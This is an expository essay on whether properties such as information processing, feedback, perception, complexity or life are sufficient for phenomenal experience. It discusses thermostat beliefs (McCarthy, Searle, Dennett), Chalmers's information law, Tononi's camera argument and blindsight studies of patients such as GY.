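# Why information processing, complexity, function and biology do not by themselves guarantee experience

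## What it means for a property to be sufficient for experience

A property is sufficient for experience if having it guarantees experience. Philosophers and scientists have considered candidates including processing information, perceiving, remembering, being complex, performing the right function and being alive. Critics tend to respond with counterexample devices, which are systems that have the proposed property but presumably no experience. A thermostat processes information, a camera registers a scene, a hard drive keeps records and a liver is alive, yet few people suppose that any of them feels anything. How much these examples can prove depends on what "experience" and "sufficient" mean.

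A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like, for the system itself, to be in a state. The wording goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that for a conscious organism "there is something it is like to be that organism". The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably doesn't feel like anything to be a stone.

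The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines experience by example, the way one might teach someone the word "furniture". The positive examples include the coloured swarm you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, a headache, a tune you run through in your head, the fright after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. The negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fats in your gut, your readiness to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four" before anyone has asked, and a picture flashed for a few milliseconds and then masked, which may affect what you do although you never see it. Experience is the obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack.

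This definition deliberately leaves open which creatures have experience. If "experience" meant sensitivity to stimuli, a snail that responds to a touch on its eyestalk would have it by definition. The snail would lack it by definition if the word meant whatever a creature can report through sophisticated introspection. In either case, we would have settled the question without learning anything about snails. The same goes for thermostats, which are sensitive to temperature.

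In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers draws a related distinction between experience and the abilities that usually come with it, such as telling stimuli apart, integrating information and reporting one's own states. A scientist explains an ability by finding a mechanism that performs it. Chalmers thinks it is a further question why performing it should come with any experience. He compares this with the case of genes. Someone who grants that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". Chalmers sees no such misunderstanding in someone who grants that the abilities have been explained but complains that experience has not. He counts Daniel Dennett among those who disagree and think that nothing remains to explain once the abilities are accounted for.

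A property is sufficient for experience if everything that has it has experience, and necessary if nothing without it has experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses elephants as an example. If all elephants have trunks, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. Confusing the two leads to bad objections. A living liver that feels nothing would be a counterexample to the claim that life is sufficient for experience. It would not be a counterexample to Seth's view that only living systems have experience, because he allows that some of them may not.

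A sufficient condition is also more than a good sign. The same encyclopedia entry describes a woman called Solange, whose presence at a seminar goes with the seminar's being good. Her contributions may make it good, or she may contribute little and be skilled at choosing good seminars. A doctor who takes a patient's speech as a sign of consciousness needs speech only to indicate consciousness, not to produce it, and can tolerate an occasional error. But a claim that a property is sufficient for experience is false if even one thing has the property without having experience. Even a thermostat would refute the claim if it had the property and no experience.

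### Logical and natural sufficiency

A property can be sufficient for experience in a stronger or a weaker sense. It is logically sufficient, the stronger sense, if having it without experience is inconceivable. It is naturally sufficient if the laws of our world rule that out. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, illustrates the difference with one mole of an ideal gas, for which pV = KT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and K a constant. Once the temperature and volume are fixed, the laws of nature allow only one pressure. But a world with a larger K, where the same temperature and volume go with a higher pressure, is coherent. Temperature and volume therefore determine the pressure naturally but not logically.

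By contrast, any world that matches ours particle for particle contains living kangaroos, with no extra law needed. Chalmers illustrates this with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Once God has created the particles, he has nothing more to do for there to be living kangaroos, but where a link is merely natural, he must also lay down a law.

Chalmers doubts that any physical property is logically sufficient for experience, because he finds it conceivable that an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person has no experience at all. Yet in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he argues that a system's functional organisation, the abstract pattern of causes and effects among its parts, is sufficient in the actual world. On this view, anything that shares a conscious brain's organisation at a fine enough grain has the same experiences, whatever it is made of. The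 two positions are consistent because, as Andreas Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the view allows for functional duplicates without experience, so long as they exist only in worlds that break our laws of nature. Chalmers points out that, similarly, we can conceive of a world without relativity without refuting Einstein's theory.

A critic therefore has to know whether the claim is about logical or natural sufficiency. A coherent description of a device that has the property but lacks experience is enough to refute logical sufficiency, even if nobody could ever build the device. Natural sufficiency is harder to refute because the device must be possible under the actual laws of nature and must really lack experience, not just be easy to imagine without it. A real device of that kind would refute both claims, since whatever is logically sufficient is also naturally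 sufficient.

### The views in dispute

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the admittedly simplistic example of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. The physical mechanism that fills this role is called the realizer, and it might be one kind of nerve activity in people and something else in a Martian. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to mousetraps rather than diamonds, because they are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. According to Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, the most common argument for functionalism starts from creatures such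 as octopuses, which plausibly feel pain with nervous systems very unlike ours. Some functionalists present the roles as an analysis of what words like "pain" mean, which commits them to saying that filling the role is logically sufficient for being in the state. Others take the roles from empirical psychology and can claim a weaker kind of sufficiency. Computational functionalists add that the relevant organisation is computational, so carrying out the right computation is sufficient for experience, whatever carries it out.

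Biological naturalists hold that experience depends on particular causal powers or processes of living systems. Seth holds this view, and Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, also names Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block and John Searle as biological naturalists. Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based and does not appeal to a vital spirit, but he doubts that computation alone could be sufficient for experience. Schwitzgebel objects that biological naturalists do not always make clear which property of animal bodies they have in mind, or why it should matter. A functionalist might agree that metabolism contributes to human experience, but hold that it does so only by filling a role that something else could fill.

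Three scientific theories also recur in the debate. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, a content is conscious when the system broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Higher-order theorists, notably the philosopher David Rosenthal, hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), experience corresponds to the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. Φ (phi) is the measure of that information.

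### The trivial realisation argument

Objections to these theories often share a skeleton, which the philosopher Henry Shevlin lays bare in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. A trivial realisation is a very simple system that has whatever mechanism a theory picks out. With M for the mechanism, the argument runs:

1. According to some theory, having M is sufficient for experience.
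2. Someone could build or design a simple system S that has M.
3. S has no experience.
4. So M is not sufficient for experience, and the theory is false.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If M guaranteed experience, S would have experience, because S has M, but S has none. In symbols, the sufficiency claim is ∀x(Mx → Ex), "everything with M has experience", which Ms and ¬Es together contradict. A defender of the theory must therefore reject a premise or give up the claim that M suffices. If S exists only as a design, the third premise has to mean that S would have no experience if someone built it.

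Shevlin asks what a theorist should conclude if such a device turned up, though he does not supply one for every theory. He thinks devices are likely to turn up because the theories identify experience with processes such as sharing information widely, and theorists give no reason why such a process should need intelligence, drives or a body. For IIT, he cites a network of simple logic gates, described by Scott Aaronson in 2014, whose Φ can be as large as one likes. Theories that tie experience to some poorly understood feature of biology escape the problem for now because they are vague, which lets their defenders say that nobody yet knows what M is.

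Most people readily grant the third premise. However, no instrument detects experience directly, and confidence that S has no experience usually rests on intuition. Philosophers disagree about whether to trust such intuitions about simple devices. Tononi rejected the premise and accepted that Aaronson's network would be conscious. This would not shock panpsychists, who think that experience or something like it occurs throughout nature.

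Shevlin sees two problems with Tononi's answer. Many people would feel bound to give some moral status to anything they considered conscious, so they would find it much harder to accept that a robot built over a weekend is conscious than that it has attention or memory. He also suggests, more tentatively, that a theory of consciousness is meant to put our existing judgements in order, in which case overturning so many of them counts against Tononi's theory. The second objection will persuade only people who already think theories have that purpose. Physics has overturned many firm judgements about matter, and few people consider that a fault in physics.

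Another way out is to deny that S really has M. Shevlin imagines a computer scientist who tries to build a machine that satisfies higher-order theory. She connects a video camera to a unit that models the surroundings, then adds a monitor that displays symbols for the unit's states, so that the machine in a sense represents what it is currently seeing. A higher-order theorist can fairly object that the unit's states are not mental states and the monitor's symbols are not thoughts, but must then explain what makes a symbol a thought, and the computer scientist may be able to build another small machine that meets that definition too. Workspace theorists can't object this way as easily. "Thought" is an everyday word that predates any theory of consciousness, but theorists introduced the technical term "global workspace" largely to explain consciousness, so they can hardly claim that its real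 meaning is still to be discovered.

Alternatively, the theorist can accept that S has M and no experience, and add a further condition. In the version Shevlin considers, the theorist keeps the theory only as an account of which states are conscious in human beings. The theory then no longer explains what experience is. It is incomplete even for humans, because if M brings experience in people but not in S, people must have something besides M. If the theorist calls this extra ingredient N, critics can look for a simple device with both M and N and raise the same objection.

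Shevlin proposes judging whole systems by broad capacities such as general intelligence, which would exclude the simplest devices from the start. He admits that this does not yet explain how to separate conscious from unconscious states within one system. The proposal also turns the intuition behind the third premise into a rule, which people who doubt that intuition will have no reason to accept.

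### Single and joint sufficiency

Adding a condition makes sense only because a property that is insufficient alone can still belong to a set that is sufficient. Fuel, oxygen and heat, for example, are each insufficient for fire. Petrol in a sealed can does not burn, nor does the oxygen in a bedroom, and a hot iron on its stand sets nothing alight. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the three together cannot produce a fire.

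It is easy to make the same mistake about experience. A hard drive stores records but does not perceive, and a camera registers scenes but is not alive. Each is a counterexample only to the claim that the one property it has is sufficient. To refute the claim that several properties are jointly sufficient, a critic needs one device that has all of them and no experience, and a few authors have tried to describe small networks that satisfy an entire theory in this way. The fire example doesn't prove the defenders right either, since many things that can't make a fire singly, such as sand, water and string, can't make one together. Anyone who claims that perception, memory and life are jointly sufficient still has to argue for it.

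In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is at least an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a match dropped in a dry barn could not burn it down without hay and air. Those particular circumstances would not have caused the fire without the match, but lightning might have burned the same barn on another day. Memory could play a similar role in human experience. It would be insufficient by itself but necessary to the way experience arises in people, while experience in some other creature arose differently. The arrangement of the parts may matter too. Petrol in the garage, air in the garden and a hot iron upstairs provide fuel, oxygen and heat, but they don't start a fire because they are too far apart.

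## Information processing and feedback: the thermostat

The thermostat is about the simplest device that philosophers have seriously discussed as a possible mind. It processes information about its surroundings and uses feedback, so if either were sufficient for experience, a thermostat would have experience.

An old-fashioned thermostat senses temperature with a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. The dial sets how far an electrical contact is from the strip, and the comparison between the room and the setting is just whether the strip has bent far enough to touch the contact. When it touches, current flows and the furnace comes on. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the furnace goes off. This is feedback, a loop in which what a system does changes what it senses next.

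Thermostats usually have a margin, so that the furnace doesn't keep switching on and off. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes one that turns the heat on a degree below the setting, turns it off a degree above, and in between leaves it as it was. It can be written as a network of two units. The first carries a number d, the setting minus the temperature. The second, y, is 1 while the heat is on and 0 while it is off, and has a connection back to itself. At each step:

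y becomes 1 if d + (2y − 1) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the setting is 20 degrees, and d is the setting minus the room temperature. When the heat is off, the sum is d − 1, so the heat comes on only when the room drops below 19. When the heat is on, the sum is d + 1, so it stays on until the room reaches 21. This rule covers everything the device does, so nobody can suspect that experience arises in some part we don't yet understand.

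### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to this thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no belief about whether the heat is on. The ascription meets most of his criteria because the beliefs are consistent, they come from observation, and the thermostat acts on them in a way that serves the goal. He preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to explain a thing's behaviour, so he would ascribe none to a stone.

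McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly being provocative. But he found such talk useful when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold up there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. It turned out instead that a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

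In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the paper that introduced the Chinese room, John Searle (1980) rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He asked readers to consider what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He thought we speak only metaphorically when we say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, and that we do so because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. If McCarthy were right, Searle argued, minds would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which he thought would be a disaster for the field. He acknowledged that he was asserting without argument that thermostats have no beliefs. He considered this one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins,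 so that any theory that denies it is false.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to include telephones and light switches. He had a point, because his claim was about most machines capable of solving problems, and Searle's list of believers left out that condition. McCarthy would ascribe beliefs to a system when that was the best way for someone to express what they knew about it. For example, a child who is told that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot can predict what the furnace will do. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just for sets that small, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be a poor one.

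Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that all it takes to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already expect. A thermostat barely qualifies. Its states are hardly about temperature, since the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear for complaints, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and this room. He sees "no magic moment" at which real representation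 begins.

This test is generous, as Dennett acknowledges. He describes an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter test. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and probably no single physiological mechanism covers all those cases and no others. They have in common that the animal wants food. A thermostat does badly by this standard because one mechanism, the bending strip, explains every occasion on which the furnace comes on.

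Settling whether a thermostat has beliefs would not settle whether it has experiences. You believe that Paris is in France even in dreamless sleep, when there is nothing it is like to be you, and a throbbing headache is an experience but hardly a belief. McCarthy deliberately ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and he did not ascribe to the thermostat any beliefs about its own states. So a thermostat might have a belief in Dennett's sense and feel nothing, and what Searle said about belief does not rule out its having some bare sensation.

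### From a small network to a thermostat

The philosopher Dan Lloyd proposed connectionist networks, in which simple units pass signals to one another, as models of conscious experience. One of his examples was NETtalk, which turns written English into speech sounds. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked, partly in fun, why the model could not be something even simpler, such as a thermostat. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. Lloyd wanted the network's states to be interpretable as a model of the world, and a thermostat's states can stand for temperature. He also wanted the network's distinctions to match ones that matter to us, and a thermostat distinguishes hot from cold.

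Unlike a thermostat, NETtalk spreads each piece of information over many units, so the same units hold several pieces at once, much as we see many aspects of a cottage at once. Chalmers suggested that a "superthermostat" with two units (an ordinary thermostat has one, leaving out the sensor) could probably do this too, but he doubted that it mattered. A creature so badly injured that it could distinguish only hot from cold would still have experience, though a very poor one.

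Chalmers concluded that Lloyd's reasoning contained either a deep insight or a terrible mistake, and he suspected both. The insight is how hard it is to name anything a system must do to have experience. It can't be reporting, because dogs and cats can't report but plausibly have experiences. Introspection also seems too strict a requirement. You can experience the edge of your visual field without thinking about that experience, and a dog might see perfectly well with no concept of seeing. Chalmers did not think complexity as such could be the answer either. The processes that give rise to experience in people, such as those behind colour vision, make certain distinctions and pass the results to the rest of the system to control behaviour, and this seemed to him to be the essential part. A thermostat does that too. The rest of its system is just one switch, but the requirement sets no minimum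 size.

The mistake is to treat a model of processing as an explanation of experience. Lloyd conceded that NETtalk has no experience and is only a model of it. Chalmers found it even harder to believe that NETtalk models experience than that it is conscious, because a model has to explain something. NETtalk might help explain how a system draws distinctions and uses them. It might even shed light on the structure of our experience, if we assume that this structure parallels the structure of our processing. But it doesn't explain why there should be any experience at all, and Chalmers argued that a bigger network wouldn't help, since it would only explain more abilities. Every model of processing has this problem, and the simplicity of Lloyd's models makes it easier to see.

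Even so, processing could be naturally sufficient for experience, because a law of nature might link the two without explaining why they are linked. Chalmers later proposed such a law.

### Information with two aspects

Chalmers makes the proposal in *The Conscious Mind*, in a chapter whose ideas he calls the most likely in the book to be entirely wrong. He takes his notion of information from the engineer Claude Shannon, who treated it as a state selected from a set of alternatives, whether or not the state is about anything. A state selected from n alternatives carries log₂ n bits. Chalmers's thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action, so each carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Physical states count as different information states only if they have different effects. A light switch can rest at many angles, but the light is either on or off, so the switch has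 two information states.

Chalmers observes that whenever we find such a structure in experience, we find the same structure in the brain. For example, simple colour experiences differ along three dimensions, and something in the visual cortex must also vary along three dimensions, or we could not compare and match colours as we do. He suggests, as a basic law, that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. A cautious version of the law covers only some of the information in the physical world, while a bold version covers all of it and implies that a thermostat has three very simple experiences. These would be far simpler than seeing an all-black, all-white or all-grey visual field. Chalmers describes an unarticulated "flash" of experience, with no thought, intelligence or sense of self.

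Chalmers makes the idea that a thermostat might have experience less strange by going down the scale of complexity. Few people doubt that dogs have experience, and a mouse perceives its surroundings in much the same way, only less richly. Below the mouse come lizards, fish and slugs, then small networks and the thermostat. If experience disappears on the way down, either it stops abruptly or it fades faster than perception does, leaving some creatures that perceive a good deal and experience very little. Chalmers finds it at least as natural to suppose that perception and experience become simpler together until both are as simple as they can be. He also thinks it would be odd if a system with n elements had no experience and one with n + 1 had some, because he doubts that experience has borderline cases in the way baldness does.

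The weak point is Chalmers's suspicion of thresholds. If we add uranium to a pile a little at a time, at some point the pile will sustain a chain reaction. This threshold is not arbitrary, because it is the point at which each fission causes, on average, one more. Chalmers could answer that we can derive this threshold from simpler facts about atoms, whereas a threshold for experience would have to be written into a basic law. But this will persuade only those who already agree that experience is basic.

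Some common objections to a conscious thermostat fail because they apply equally to brains. You can build a thermostat without adding experience, and you will find no subject inside it. But parents also make a brain without adding experience, and no surgeon has found a subject among the neurons. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), a review of Chalmers's book, Searle objected among other things that simple systems lack the structure that consciousness requires. Chalmers responded in a letter to The New York Review of Books that this was the claim at issue and that Searle had given no argument for it.

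A more serious worry is that the bold law produces far too much experience. On Chalmers's definition, there is information wherever there is causation, including in a compact-disc player, a stomach and a rock that expands in the sun. Your brain also contains plenty of information that you aren't conscious of. Chalmers replies that this information may come with experiences that belong to other subjects inside your head. And since there are many slightly different ways of dividing up the effects of a brain state, some of these subjects might have almost the same experiences as you. He finds these near-duplicates harder to accept than a conscious thermostat. He therefore considers limiting the law to information that the system amplifies, or to certain active kinds of causation, though he doesn't settle on a limit. He also allows that thermostats might have only "protophenomenal" properties,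 from which experiences are made but which are not themselves experiences. With any such limit, information processing is no longer sufficient for experience by itself, because experience also depends on whatever distinguishes the right kind of information.

### Replies to the conscious thermostat

In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette doubts that a thermostat is conscious, without relying on the intuition that the idea is absurd. He argues that there is no temperature from the thermostat's own perspective. If you replaced the sensor with another kind, or with a random number generator, the rest of the device would work exactly as before. Only an outside observer can connect its states with the warmth of the room, so it can't be conscious of temperature.

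This is a good objection to the claim that the thermostat feels hot and cold, and Dennett made much the same point about its beliefs. But it does not show that the thermostat feels nothing. A reader of Brette's post remarked that a current fed into his visual cortex would make him see a spot of light with no light present. The objection has even less force against Chalmers's law, because information in his sense doesn't have to be about anything. Swapping the sensor would leave the thermostat with the same possible states and the same effects, so under his law it would have the same flashes of experience.

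Brette's second argument comes from the television series *Bewitched*, in which Samantha twitches her nose and everybody else freezes. Surely they experience nothing until she unfreezes them. Brette infers that a device in a fixed state also experiences nothing, since time has in effect stopped for it. At most, this rules out experience in a thermostat between switchings, and Chalmers had already wondered whether a thermostat would need to be in flux. The comparison is also imperfect, because nothing causes anything in the frozen scene, whereas current still flows through a thermostat that has settled at "on" and keeps the furnace lit.

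Brette then imagines a tiny scientist inside the device, who can observe only a signal with two values. If the heating comes on automatically, he learns only that the signal flips back and forth. If he can choose when to heat and remember what he did, he will find that heating changes the signal after a delay, and that once he stops, the time it takes to change back depends on how long he heated. Laws like these would give him something like a concept of temperature. An ordinary thermostat also forms a feedback loop with the room, but it can't choose when to heat or remember what it did, so feedback alone isn't enough to discover even these simple laws.

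Functionalists can agree with much of this. Few of them ever claimed that every kind of information processing is sufficient for experience. A thermostat, for example, has no state that comes close to filling the role they give to pain. Its "too cold" state has one normal cause and one effect, and the thermostat has no wishes or worries for that state to interact with. In terms of Shevlin's argument, functionalists deny that the thermostat has the mechanism they had in mind.

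That is a fair answer, but functionalists still have to say how rich the role must be. Dennett's improved thermostat shows how one might enrich it bit by bit, and it matters little if there is no definite point at which belief begins. But if Chalmers is right that experience has no borderline cases, experience must begin at a definite point, and functionalists should be able to say something about where. They can reply that he is wrong and that a slug, for example, might be a borderline case. Neither side has a decisive argument here.

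Panpsychists can accept that the thermostat has experience. It is then no counterexample, and they don't have to find where experience begins. But they have to explain what is special about us, which is a version of Searle's complaint that the mind would be everywhere. Chalmers answers that only systems with complex, coherent cognitive structures, shaped by evolution, have anything like our experiences. Even so, he was much less confident of panpsychism than of his view that experience is a further feature of the world, tied to the physical by laws.

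### If you don't share the intuition

Even if you have no firm opinion about whether a thermostat feels anything, you can follow the description of the strip, the contact and the furnace without finding a contradiction in the thought that no experience is involved. If that thought is coherent, processing information and using feedback are not logically sufficient for experience, whether or not real thermostats have any. Anyone who says that brains are conscious because they process information must either accept that thermostats are conscious or name something that brains do and thermostats don't.

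The thermostat example can't show that information processing is not naturally sufficient for experience. For that we would need to know that some actual thermostat has no experience, and we can't learn that by watching one. The strip and the contact fully explain when the furnace comes on, so a thermostat with Chalmers's flash of experience would switch at 19 and 21 degrees just like one without it.

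## Perception: the camera

A camera takes in far more information than a thermostat, so it is a better test of whether experience is a matter of how much information a system handles. Tononi used it this way in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), after a simpler example. In that example, you face a blank screen that switches on and off, and you say "light" or "dark" each time. A photodiode, a basic light sensor, sits beside you and beeps when the screen is on. You and the photodiode both tell light from dark, but presumably only you see anything.

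Tononi suggests that the difference lies in how many alternatives each state rules out. The photodiode has only two states, so its beep carries 1 bit, as much as a coin toss. You have an enormous number of possible states. If the screen showed random frames from every film anyone could make, each frame would put you in a different state, and seeing plain light rules out all those other states.

But a camera can also enter a different state for every film frame. Tononi imagines one whose sensor consists of a million photodiodes with two states each, so the sensor has 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible states, which corresponds to 1,000,000 bits. Yet nobody, he writes, would believe that the camera is conscious. He points out that its photodiodes have no effect on one another. The camera would perform exactly as before if you cut the sensor into a million separate photodiodes, whereas disconnecting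 the parts of a brain that underlie consciousness is disastrous. He concludes that a conscious system must also integrate its information, and Φ measures this integration.

This argument is about the quantity of information, not about perception. A million tossed coins also have 2^1,000,000 possible states, and they don't perceive anything.

In *The Problem with Phi* (2015), Michael Cerullo doubts that the photodiode example supports Tononi's theory in particular. He invents a deliberately trivial rival theory, on which experience depends on information that travels in loops. It explains the difference between a photodiode and a brain just as well, since the brain has many such loops and the photodiode has none. Cerullo also reports that Tononi later found it intuitive that a single photodiode could be conscious. The camera example can still hold if Tononi is right about this, because a million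 faintly conscious photodiodes would not add up to one subject that sees the whole picture.

Showing that perceiving is not sufficient for experience takes a further argument, and the camera is not a good example to use in it. A camera perceives if perceiving just means responding to a scene in a way that depends on what is there. But if perceiving includes recognising things and acting on them, an ordinary camera doesn't perceive, so it isn't a counterexample. People perceive on any definition, so researchers have looked for things that people perceive without experiencing them.

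### Blindsight

The best-known cases involve damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. Patients say they are blind in the part of the visual field that the damaged tissue served. In *Blindsight revisited*, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz (1996) describes how researchers tested some of these patients with methods designed for animals, which require a choice on every trial whether or not the subject sees anything. The patients could turn their eyes towards a light or choose correctly between alternatives, while insisting they were blind there and "just guessing". This ability became known as blindsight. The signals have other routes into the brain. The retina projects to ten places, and the pathways that bypass the primary visual cortex contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve.

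The most closely studied patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a road accident at the age of eight, and with it his vision on the right. In one experiment that Weiskrantz describes, a spot moved in one of two directions in GY's blind field. GY pressed one of two keys to indicate the direction, guessing if he had to, and one of two other keys to indicate whether he had had any experience of the spot, however slight. As the experimenters reduced the contrast, he reported awareness much less often but still judged the direction well. He also did well with slow-moving spots, for which he reported no awareness.

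Another patient, DB, could detect some things better in his blind field than in his sighted one. Trevethan and colleagues (2006) found that he could detect a pattern with 8% contrast on the blind side but needed 12% on the sighted side. According to Scientific American's *Blindsight*, DB found the tests hard work on his sighted side but effortless on his blind side, because he was only guessing there.

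Monkeys can also recover a good deal of vision without the primary visual cortex. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Nicholas Humphrey describes coaxing a monkey called Helen, who at first seemed completely blind, into reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she was running around a complex arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts. A monkey can't tell us whether it sees anything, but Weiskrantz reports that Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found a way to test this. They trained monkeys with damage on one side to press a separate panel whenever no light appeared in the good half of the visual field. When a light then appeared in the blind half, the monkeys pressed the "no light" panel, although other tests had shown that they could locate such lights well. This suggests that they didn't consciously see the lights, but they might also have pressed that panel because the lights looked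 too unlike the ones they had learned about.

Most patients with this kind of damage show no blindsight. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* (2018), for example, twelve patients guessed about lights, faces and shapes in their blind fields, and none did better than chance. But one genuine case of blindsight would refute the claim that perception guarantees experience.

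### Weak experience or none?

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that there are no such exceptions among these patients. He thinks they do have experiences in the blind field, but that these are so poor and so unlike normal vision that the patients don't call them seeing.

His argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to say so. The visual system's response to a faint light varies from moment to moment, and so does its response to no light. We can draw each as a bell curve. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, written d′. To answer "Was there a light?", the person needs a criterion, a level of response above which they say yes, and cautious people set it high. But if the light appears in one of two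 intervals and the person only has to say which, they can choose the interval with the stronger response, however weak.

If d′ is 2 and a person sets the criterion two standard deviations above the neutral point, halfway between the peaks, they will say yes on only about 16% of the trials with a light. The same person will choose the right interval about 92% of the time. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY was about this cautious when he had to answer yes or no, but had almost no bias when choosing an interval. So he could deny seeing the light and still guess very well without having two kinds of vision.

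The calculation doesn't tell us whether GY experienced the responses that fell below his criterion. Phillips thinks he did. Berit Brogaard and Dimitria Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, reply that the two-interval test is free of this kind of bias, so bias can't explain GY's performance on it. Phillips agrees that the test is free of bias, but he thinks bias affects what GY says when asked whether he saw anything, and those answers are the only reason anyone calls his vision unconscious.

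Phillips gives a similar explanation of an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and Cowey asked GY where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. When a high-contrast pattern appeared in his blind field, he wrongly chose its location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him where it had appeared (64%). Persaud and Cowey inferred that the information was unconscious, since otherwise he would have used it to avoid the pattern. Phillips suggests that GY may have chosen the location with the stronger signal as usual, and switched to the other only when he thought he had seen the pattern. If he had a strict idea of what counts as seeing, he would then repeatedly choose the pattern's location by mistake.

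Some patients do report faint experiences when they have more than two answers to choose from. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016), a patient called SL rated her experience on a four-point scale while judging whether patches in her blind field were light or dark grey. When the patches were easy to tell apart, she almost always reported at least a brief glimpse. She was right on 66% of trials with a brief glimpse and 77% of trials where she saw the patch almost clearly. When the patches were hard to tell apart, she reported no experience on 79% of trials, and on those she was right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a more recent review, cites studies with such scales as evidence that blindsight may be weak conscious vision, though it allows that some blindsight may be unconscious. SL's results show that she had no unconscious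 ability to judge these patches, but they can't show the same about GY, because he did much better than chance on trials where he reported nothing.

Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients have some experience in the blind field, but deny that this experience explains what the patients can do. Persaud and colleagues showed the patient GY weaker patterns on his good side, so that he could tell them apart equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, so he wasn't simply more cautious about everything on the blind side. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely there than on the good side. It seems he knew he was generally good at guessing, but often couldn't tell which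 guesses were good.

Phillips replies that equal performance does not mean equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lit lamp, while someone who can't recognise shapes can tell from the colour. If GY's experiences on the two sides of his visual field were very different, he might well apply different standards to them. Michel and Lau ask what the experiences in the blind field are supposed to be like, since a vague feeling that something has happened can't help anyone tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. To explain GY's success, Phillips has to say that GY experiences the particular features he distinguishes, which GY denies. I think this is the hardest point for Phillips to answer, although an experience of a feature could perhaps be too faint to describe and still guide a guess.

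Michel and Lau also think the brain may apply a criterion of its own. Neurons that respond to elephants probably fire now and then while you read this, but you don't have a faint experience of an elephant. Signals below a certain level may produce no experience, however ready the person is to say yes. If so, GY's answers could reflect either a high threshold for experience or a high threshold for reporting it. We couldn't tell which from his behaviour alone.

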